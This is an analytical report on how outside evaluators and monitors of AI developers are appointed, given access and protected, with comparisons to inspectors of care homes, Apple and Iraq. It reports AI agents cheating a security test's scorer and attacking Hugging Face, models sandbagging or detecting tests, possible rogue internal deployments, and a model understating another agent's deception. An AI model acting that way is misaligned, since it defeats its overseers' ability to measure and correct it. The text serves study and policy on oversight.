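Compliance improved at homes whose inspectors believed in reintegrative shaming, which meant telling managers plainly that they had broken the rules without treating them as enemies. It fell by about as much at homes with stigmatising inspectors. Tolerant inspectors also got worse results than the reintegrative ones.

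The findings call for some caution because they support a theory that Braithwaite had invented. Nobody assigned inspectors to homes at random, and the questionnaires recorded what inspectors believed, which may differ from how they behaved. The study also measured compliance through inspectors' ratings, which could understate the damage done by hostile inspectors if managers hid more from them, and overstate the improvement under respectful inspectors if they grew fond of a home. The study is better evidence about which style changes a company's conduct than about which detects more violations.

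A related comparison is relevant to vague promises such as "adequate time". *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), by John and Valerie Braithwaite, found that Australian inspectors applying 31 broad standards agreed with each other more often than American inspectors applying hundreds of precise rules. The Americans had too many rules to check them all, so each inspector concentrated on different ones. Australian teams discussed each standard with staff and residents and had to reach a shared judgement. AI evaluators don't yet have the years of practice and thousands of visits in which inspectors could settle what the standards meant.

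### Apple and Michael Bromwich

In July 2013, Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, ruled that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices. She ordered the company to accept an outside monitor for two years. That October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer and former Justice Department inspector general. Apple had to pay his fees but could not dismiss him.

Apple and Bromwich fell out within weeks. He asked early on to meet senior executives and board members, including the chief executive, Tim Cook. Apple replied that the order gave it 90 days to revise its training and policies before he reviewed them, and that its executives were busy. It also objected to his rate of $1,100 an hour and to a first bill of about $138,000 for two weeks' work. Bromwich answered that companies he monitored normally let him start by meeting the people in charge. In his first months he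 interviewed 11 people, most of them lawyers, for a total of about 13 hours. He described this as far less access than he had in his earlier monitorships.

Apple asked Judge Cote to remove its monitor, accusing him of running a roving investigation and of having a financial interest in prolonging it. She refused in January 2014, finding that Apple had done more to obstruct the monitor than to settle its complaints with him.

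In February, the appeals court left Bromwich in place but narrowed his role. He could check whether Apple had adequate antitrust policies and training and whether its employees understood them, but he could not investigate whether employees were breaking antitrust law. He could demand only the documents and interviews he needed for that task. In 2015, the same court upheld the refusal to remove him, although it criticised him for submitting a statement supporting the government's case against Apple.

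After the courts ruled, Bromwich's access improved. His first report, in April 2014, described a promising start to Apple's new programme, with much still to do. In October 2015, the Justice Department advised against extending his term, saying that Apple had put meaningful policies in place, and Judge Cote let the monitorship end.

It's hard to say how much of the conflict was due to Bromwich's manner. Apple thought it had done nothing wrong and was still appealing the judgment, so it might have fought a gentler monitor too. Court appointment kept Bromwich in the job after Apple demanded his removal, and no evaluator now working at an AI developer could count on that protection. But it did not get him prompt access, and his early demands led to a ruling that narrowed his powers. If the same dispute arose at an AI developer, the company might release a new model before the judges decided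 whom the monitor could interview.

The fee dispute was avoidable. Gujarat fixed its auditors' fees in advance, and the Justice Department now caps its monitors' hourly rates. An AI monitor whose budget is settled before it starts would at least not have to argue about money while asking for interviews.

### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

International inspections in Iraq offer a rare chance to compare confrontational and cooperative monitors in the same country, on much the same subject. The United Nations Security Council chose the inspecting bodies, so none of them depended on Iraq for work.

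Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked Iraq's nuclear material cooperatively, through scheduled visits to the sites Iraq had declared. Its inspectors missed a large secret weapons programme, part of it at the same complex they were visiting. Their methods could confirm what Iraq told them but were badly suited to finding what it left out. An evaluator who examines only the training run an AI developer has selected is in a similar position.

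After the war, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. It put the IAEA in charge of the nuclear inspections and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), in charge of the rest. Both now had the right to go anywhere without notice. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away equipment for enriching uranium. In September, inspectors found documents on the nuclear weapons programme in Baghdad and refused to give them up, so Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

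Surprise and compulsion clearly worked in those years, but so did cooperation from outsiders. Iraq denied having made biological weapons until UNSCOM learned from suppliers that the country had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but it admitted putting them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the programmes, fled to Jordan that August. A monitor of AI developers could also use suppliers' records, by comparing a company's account of its training runs with records from data centres and chip suppliers.

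UNSCOM became more confrontational as it looked for what it thought Iraq was still hiding. From 1996 it targeted the security services that it believed were moving evidence around, and tried to enter their offices and presidential sites. Many of its inspectors were on loan from governments, including the American government, and UNSCOM relied on those governments for intelligence. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. In early 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to spy on Iraq.

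Their replacement was the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA. Its inspectors were UN employees and were not supposed to report to their own governments. Blix wanted them to be firm without humiliating anyone. They returned to Iraq in November 2002, still with the right to arrive without notice.

| | UNSCOM, 1991–98 | IAEA in Iraq, 1991–98 | UNMOVIC, 2002–03 |
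|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Increasingly confrontational, with surprise searches of security sites | Intrusive at first, then more technical and formal | Surprise visits, with a polite manner |
| Staff | Many on loan from governments | Mainly the agency's own staff, with outside experts | UN employees |
| Main results | Oversaw the destruction of 48 long-range missiles and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents, and exposed the biological programme | Mapped and dismantled the nuclear programme, and found no sign of remaining capability | Made 731 inspections at 411 sites in under four months, and oversaw the destruction of about 70 banned missiles |
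| How it ended | Withdrew just before the air strikes of December 1998, after which Iraq refused to readmit it | Left with UNSCOM, returned in 2002 | Withdrew before the invasion of March 2003 |

UNMOVIC found no stocks of banned weapons beyond some empty chemical warheads. The IAEA, which returned at the same time, found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Both turned out to be right. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

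Iraq had destroyed many of these weapons secretly and without keeping full records. UNSCOM therefore couldn't account for them and suspected that Iraq still had them. That suspicion was reasonable given Iraq's record of lying, but it shows how a monitor who presumes concealment can mistake missing records for hidden weapons. An AI developer that deleted its test logs for innocent reasons could have the same difficulty clearing itself.

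A polite monitor might not have done better than UNSCOM in 1991. UNMOVIC arrived after UNSCOM had destroyed most of what there was to find, and while an invasion force was gathering nearby. Blix credited much of Iraq's cooperation to that military pressure. The IAEA also had an easier task than UNSCOM, because a nuclear programme needs large, distinctive equipment, whereas a small room can hide bacteria. Still, UNMOVIC's record suggests that a monitor loses little by being courteous if it keeps its power to arrive unannounced. UNSCOM's record also suggests that inspectors' loyalties can damage their credibility more than their manners do. AI companies similarly fear that evaluators will pass their secrets to rivals.

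Under every style, the legal right to interview staff alone was of limited use while the staff were afraid of their own government. The Security Council had given UNMOVIC the right to interview anyone in Iraq without officials present, but many Iraqi scientists asked for an official or a tape recorder in the room, presumably because they feared what would happen if nobody could prove what they had said. Blix told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that his inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and only 10 had accepted on UNMOVIC's terms, 7 of them in the previous week.

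### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Employees at AI companies have far less to fear, but they can lose their jobs. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research team that examined the incident.

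Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also quotes his view that the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor how AI agents reason. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, and that the IT department had failed to remove access she had once needed for her work.

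OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation found all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. They said the investigation also found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

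Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and neither side has said exactly what information was shared. The case doesn't prove retaliation, since a company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person works on safety.

The effect on other staff may be similar whoever is right. An employee deciding whether to tell METR about a skipped test now knows that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact, but not what that contact did wrong, so the cautious choice is to say nothing. The three researchers had asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. thezvi argued in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that clear and reasonable rules on this would be an important early test of the company. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The terms it announced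 in November settled part of the question by restricting its assessors to employees it had approved.

The case also shows the limits of a cooperative style. METR and Redwood Research had investigated OpenAI at its invitation and on its terms. They relied on the staff who answered their questions but had no power to protect those staff afterwards. According to thezvi, Balesni also recalled that outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access in the week he left. Such negotiations give a monitor a motive not to protest about what happened to its contact.

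### What METR asked for in October

On 14 October, METR proposed terms to developers that included private staff interviews and timely publication, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that this would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

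The proposals are cooperative in manner, but two of them have a confrontational element. A private interview keeps managers out of the room, and timely publication lets an evaluator criticise a decision while the company can still change it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disputed whether Anthropic's models of 15 July had stayed below one of the company's early warning thresholds, but it appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. METR caused only part of that delay, since Anthropic's own report did not come out until August. Such delays matter because criticism has less effect on decisions if it arrives after the next model.

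Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that, to protect trade secrets, AI companies were considering having employees observe embedded evaluators as they worked. An observer could stop an evaluator from copying a secret design, but could also see who came to talk to the evaluator. That would deter staff from talking, much as the officials who sat in on interviews in Iraq did. A company worried about leaks could instead watch what evaluators copy from its computers, without watching their conversations.

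UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR. This lets employees answer questions without first asking a lawyer. But the encouragement comes from managers, who can withdraw it, and an employee might reasonably wonder whether it extends to criticising those managers.

### Protecting the people who talk

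A protected channel would let employees speak to a monitor without their employer learning who they were, and the employer would be barred from punishing them if it found out. The channel would need a private way for employees to contact the monitor, interviewees chosen by the monitor, and an outside investigator for complaints of retaliation.

Interviewing some employees at random would help a monitor hide the identity of those who approach it. If it speaks only to people who have approached it, the company can easily guess where a finding came from. When the monitor interviews 40 of a team's 200 members every year, a finding could have come from any of the 40.

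Suppose that 5 of those 200 people know that the company skipped a promised test. A random sample of 40 has a 68% chance of including at least one of them. If fear leaves each of them with only a one-in-ten chance of telling the monitor when interviewed, the monitor has about a 10% chance of hearing about the skipped test. If protection raises each person's chance of telling to nine in ten, the monitor's chance rises to 63%. Without protection, interviewing 80 people instead of 40 would give the monitor only about an 18% chance.

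A tip from an insider could help a confrontational monitor choose which of thousands of training runs to inspect. Without that knowledge, surprise is of little use. Insiders could also explain an innocent gap in the records before the monitor made an accusation, which is help that UNSCOM badly needed. A cooperative monitor could use insiders to check what managers told it. It could then stay on good terms with managers without having to take their word, and would be less likely to mistake a company's friendliness for honesty.

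American aviation has had a confidential channel for reporting mistakes since the 1970s. In 1975 the FAA, which regulates aviation, invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes. But the FAA also punishes people for breaking its rules, so the next year it had NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, collect the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA waives penalties for many accidental violations if the person reports them within ten days, but not for crimes or deliberate violations. Pilots now send in tens of thousands of reports a year. This suggests that confidential reports should not go to anyone who can punish the person making them, whether a regulator or an employer.

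The law protects only some of what an AI company's staff might say. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids the largest developers from punishing certain safety employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to deal with it. This protection doesn't cover reports to an evaluator the company has invited in. A legislature could extend it to such reports without changing who appoints evaluators, though a monitor that belonged to a public authority might be easier to fit into existing law.

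Protection would also need limits, because some employees will pass on rumours, pursue grudges or reveal secrets unrelated to safety. A monitor would have to confirm a tip from records or a second person before publishing it, and keep unrelated secrets to itself. Apollo's terms at OpenAI already require Apollo to have independent proof or OpenAI's attestation before publishing what an employee has said. Requiring independent proof would be sensible in any protected channel, but an employee who wanted to stay anonymous could hardly ask OpenAI for an attestation.

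## What have evaluators admitted by AI developers been able to find and publish?

Evaluators have worked without protected channels or legal powers, using only the access AI developers chose to give them, but they have still published some unwelcome findings. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, eight weeks after the company's chief executive had called for a slowdown. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers largely have to trust METR's conclusions.

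### The case for letting developers choose

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded to share safety practices, set out the industry's view in a 2025 report on outside assessments. It argued that very few people can both draw out everything a model can do and judge whether the result is dangerous, which may take years of training in biology or computer security. On this view, a developer can bring in the right specialist at the right time because it knows which skills its staff lack and when a model is approaching a dangerous threshold.

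Security is the forum's other main concern. It wants assessors to show that they can protect secrets before they receive any, and then to see only what they need. Evaluators are targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its keys for using a company's AI models. The key worked only for public models, and METR and an outside consultant found no sign that the thief had got any further. But a monitor that a regulator appointed to all six signatories of the White House accord would interest thieves at least as much. The risk of theft is a reason to have few monitors and protect them well, whoever chooses them.

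Outside investigators can also publish quickly when a developer invites them, a point the forum didn't dwell on. OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the investigators it invited published their report five weeks later. Apple's court-appointed monitor, by contrast, spent his first months arguing about access.

The forum's report is less helpful on whether companies keep their promises. It describes three jobs for outsiders: confirming a developer's own tests, testing the model by different methods, and lending the developer expertise, which is assistance rather than oversight. The report leaves out assessments of regulatory compliance and assumes the developer will decide when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment should go.

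### From GPT-4 to four companies at once

The strongest argument for voluntary access is how much it has grown. In 2023, METR's staff, then part of another nonprofit, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later asked people not to call this work an audit. It had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its results would affect the release. It couldn't train GPT-4 further to see what abilities that might bring out, and it never saw the version that OpenAI released.

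By 2025, METR could publish more, but OpenAI still set narrow limits. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked METR to review its tests of whether criminals could retrain the model to be dangerous. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so fundamental criticisms that would take months to address were out of scope.

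METR's report on GPT-5 that summer went through a review in which some material was redacted, including details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the redactions hadn't affected the report's conclusions or tone. He considered such a review reasonable because METR had not intended the report as formal oversight.

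For the *Frontier Risk Report* of early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

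The companies controlled which private evidence appeared, but they had no right to approve the report, so METR controlled its conclusions. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

METR was unusually frank in writing that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected both the project's design and smaller judgements. It challenged redactions only when they seemed important, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

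METR acknowledged that its need to keep access affected what it wrote, as one would expect from the repeat-business argument, though leaving out a weak claim may simply be good practice, and METR stands by what it published. Avoiding comparisons also made the findings more acceptable to the companies, because a warning about all four doesn't single out any of them or help customers choose the safest.

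### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

In its most important assessment so far, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster progress leaves less time to make each model safe.

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and records of how efficiently it trained its models. METR also conducted about 15 interviews. According to thezvi, the interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed beforehand but excluded the most sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to supply relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. METR thought they knew more about the subject than anyone else at the company, which made them very useful but also meant that METR depended on Anthropic's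 staff for much of what it knew.

The main estimate comes from an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that the index for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence.

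METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it guessed that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration but considered that figure very uncertain. It saw no convincing sign of anything that would slow progress within 12 months, although it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as more data arrived.

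This was valuable work that no outsider could have done. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reported that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. As thezvi pointed out, METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, so the data seem to have changed their minds.

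### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any private information in it, and METR could tell the public that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, and METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

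Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

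McCandlish's explanation is plausible, since a list of the methods that doubled a company's progress would be very valuable to its competitors. But a company could give the same explanation to hide weak evidence or an embarrassing detail, and readers of the public version can't tell which is the case. A neutral body would have faced the same dilemma, but it could at least have read the full report before deciding what to remove.

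The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for slower progress midway through the study, but it also supported his argument that AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could have been the largest such sale ever, and evidence of rapid progress might attract investors even if it worried regulators. The timing doesn't show that the sale influenced anyone, and McCandlish said that the work had begun well before Anthropic agreed to admit embedded evaluators. But because the finding could also have helped Anthropic, the report is weaker evidence that the company would allow evaluators to publish a finding that was purely bad for business.

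METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report is a better test. METR compared the public version with a private one and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic had said in the report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's doubling is relative to Anthropic's own past, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other. METR still told the public that the report understated the acceleration, and it could do so only because Anthropic had shown it the private version.

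### The Hugging Face inquiry

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study what its agents had done. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI, without payment. They talked to staff and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions, including the agents' reasoning.

The investigators found, in a 91-page report, that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on a security test, and that 700 of these had joined the attack. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reported their explanation that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. Press accounts had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

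OpenAI seems to have withheld little that fell within the agreed scope. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

The scope restricted the investigation much more than the redactions did. The data came almost entirely from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI had disclosed that agents had been using such message boards since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) listed other questions that the agreement excluded: whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

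These were the questions closest to OpenAI's commitments. The public learned the answer to the first from OpenAI itself. In a report published the same day, the company admitted that it learned of the breach about a week after it happened, and that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. The investigators had not seen that report before publication and did not confirm its contents. OpenAI says it also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings, but the company chose them too.

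OpenAI deserves some credit. Platformer pointed out that no American law required it to make so much public, and METR called the access an excellent precedent. A company that wanted to bury the incident wouldn't have handed over the agents' reasoning. But the investigators had agreed not to examine the safeguards, so it's hard to praise the investigation for finding no fault with them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

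METR has reviewed parts of every risk report that Anthropic has published since the pilot in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the pilot as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later take on under its safety framework. Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review several times as METR asked for more evidence (METR, 2025). METR acknowledged that its methods would not have been robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

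METR published the most critical review in May 2026. Three months earlier, Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the limited choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument ignored the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could automate all of it. Six months later, METR found something close to this at Anthropic.

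Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the model's public record since release suggested this. The finding was therefore unfavorable to Anthropic's reasoning but not to its model. It also came too late to affect the model's release in February.

Much of Anthropic's evidence for that report was private, including its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw some of this evidence, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out of the public report. For the separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage human work, METR (2026) had an unredacted copy and judged the evidence generally clear.

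These reviews are the best evidence that an evaluator chosen by the developer can criticise it and be invited back. METR publicly criticised Anthropic in May, and from August the company gave it more access than ever. But one friendly relationship doesn't show how other developers would react, and Anthropic stood to gain from appearing open to criticism shortly before a share sale.

### When the tests stop working

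Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for signs of deception but, in February 2026, "declined to provide any formal assessment", according to its *A Science of Scheming* page. Anthropic explained in the model's documentation that Apollo had often seen the model remark that it was being tested, and thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

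Apollo used its independence well when it declined to give an assessment. It normally charges its clients, and it could easily have written a reassuring paragraph instead. Nothing in the published account suggests that Anthropic withheld information. But Apollo's refusal could not delay the release, and Anthropic released the model on the day it published Apollo's decision.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes good results hard to interpret. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists several cases. In 2025, Apollo found that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strongly aware of being tested and sometimes deliberately did badly. In May 2026, it found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. Apollo also reported that the simple tests it once used as early warnings of deception did not reliably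 predict results on more realistic tests.

Other tests have become too easy. If a model scores close to 100%, the test can no longer measure how much more the model can do. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best tests of whether models could automate research had reached this point by August, and the company expressed less confidence in its conclusion that the risk was low. When tests are too easy, evaluators have to rely more on surveys, interviews and judgement, which are harder for a second monitor to check and easier for a company to influence.

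Evaluators also increasingly need AI's help. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the three investigators couldn't read every record, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. In one case, its summary understated how deceptive an agent had been. The investigators also couldn't run new experiments on the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down.

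The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges weaknesses in other kinds of assessment. Someone who reviews a test's design can't see mistakes in how the developer carried it out. Someone who reviews a safety argument sees documents describing how the safeguards should work, which may differ from how they do work. Having a regulator choose the evaluator wouldn't remove any of these problems. A regulator could require more time and better records, but it couldn't stop a model from detecting a test.

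A test of one model can reveal little about the company that developed it, as two events in July show. On 9 July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, for which Apollo had found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic deception than in the comparison models. By then, OpenAI's agents were already coordinating on the message board. Apollo wasn't necessarily wrong, since GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. But the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a test of GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't have uncovered the prototype's activity.

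### Mostly models, rarely commitments

These assessments covered many different questions, but hardly any of them checked whether a developer had kept a promise.

| Assessment | What the evaluators examined | Did they check a commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Early versions of the models | No |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI's methods for testing the model | Partly, because the tests applied a threshold from OpenAI's safety framework |
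| *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | Models that four companies used internally, and the safeguards around them | No |
| Anthropic's risk reports, 2025–26 | Anthropic's arguments and evidence | Partly, because the latest review disputed whether Anthropic had stayed below a threshold in its framework |
| Hugging Face inquiry, 2026 | The behaviour of OpenAI's agents over about a week | No |
| Anthropic's pace, 2026 | How quickly its models were improving | No, although the result is relevant to promises about pace |
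| Apollo's published assessments, 2024–26 | Whether models could deceive people or tended to do so | No |

Some of the work on safeguards comes close to checking whether developers keep their commitments. In March 2026, a METR researcher finished three weeks of attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. Tests like this show whether a safeguard works, which matters more to the public than whether a company followed its procedures. But they don't show whether the company kept its commitments, because it could keep a promise to use a weak safeguard, or skip a promised step and have the safeguard work anyway by luck.

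The clearest dispute about a commitment is over the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, concluded from METR's findings on Anthropic's pace that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She was giving her personal view, which thezvi quoted. McCandlish said Anthropic would explain in its own analysis where it stood against the framework. METR and its staff can disagree publicly, but because the framework is voluntary, Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold and what to do next.

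### What the published record leaves out

Critical reports show that evaluators disclose some of the problems they find, but not what share of problems they detect or disclose. An evaluator that publishes six criticisms of a company may have found six problems or thirty. The backchecks in Gujarat could measure that share, but no one has done the equivalent for METR's or Apollo's work.

Some problems become public only because the company later reveals them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that one of the filters meant to stop its models from helping with chemical or biological weapons had a gap that the company didn't notice for 11 months. None of METR's published reviews covered that part of Anthropic's risk reports. Readers who took METR's generally favourable conclusions to mean that Anthropic's safeguards were in order would have been mistaken, though METR never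 claimed that they were.

Missing reports are even harder to interpret. Apollo's list of assessments includes three OpenAI models and one from Meta released after Claude Opus 4.6, the latest in July 2026, but no later Anthropic model. The list doesn't give a reason. Apollo may have been too busy or decided that its tests no longer worked on Claude, or Anthropic may not have asked. Similarly, companies could leave the four-company project silently, so the public report could have looked the same if a fifth company had joined and left.

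Redactions are the easiest kind of omission to check, because the missing text still exists. Anthropic and METR both have the full report on the company's pace, and anyone with authority to read it could compare it with the public version, as New York's banking regulator did with consultants' drafts. thezvi supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. A subpoena would reveal what Anthropic removed from METR's report, but not what METR chose to leave out before Anthropic saw it.

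## How could monitors of AI developers be appointed by a neutral body?

METR and Apollo could examine AI developers only because the developers gave them access. Lawmakers have begun to require outside checks, but most of the new rules and bills still let the developer choose who does them. A few proposals would give that choice to an insurer, a common fund or a government.

### Audits that the law already requires

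A law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 made Illinois the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, from 1 January 2028, be audited every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must hire the auditor themselves.

According to Cooley (2026), the auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and identify any serious departures. Evaluators have mostly not done this work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to a state agency and the attorney general. The law therefore sets the audit's scope and prevents the developer from hiding the result, but the developer still selects and pays the auditor.

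Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. This rule clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether the rule excludes Accenture, which earns money from projects that use Claude, or METR, which receives free use of models.

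California and New York have no equivalent duty. New York's legislature passed one, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models. Each company finds its own evaluators, and can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company finds no one qualified after a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company little reason to search hard.

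Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also given the European Commission a much stronger power, to demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. This is close to purely appointed monitoring, but the Commission can use the power only when a company's documents aren't enough to tell whether it is complying, or to investigate a serious risk. It therefore doesn't give any company a regular monitor.

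Large online platforms in the EU have regular audits under the Digital Services Act. Each platform chooses and pays its auditor, but the auditor can't sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. If the auditor finds fault, the platform has a month to carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. These rules would not obviously cover Accenture's conflict of interest either, because that conflict comes from selling Claude to other companies rather than from selling services to Anthropic.

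### Licensed verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments license private regulators to oversee AI developers. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and each developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The private regulators write the detailed rules, check compliance and compete to find better methods. The government supervises the regulators instead of the developers, and can take away a regulator's licence.

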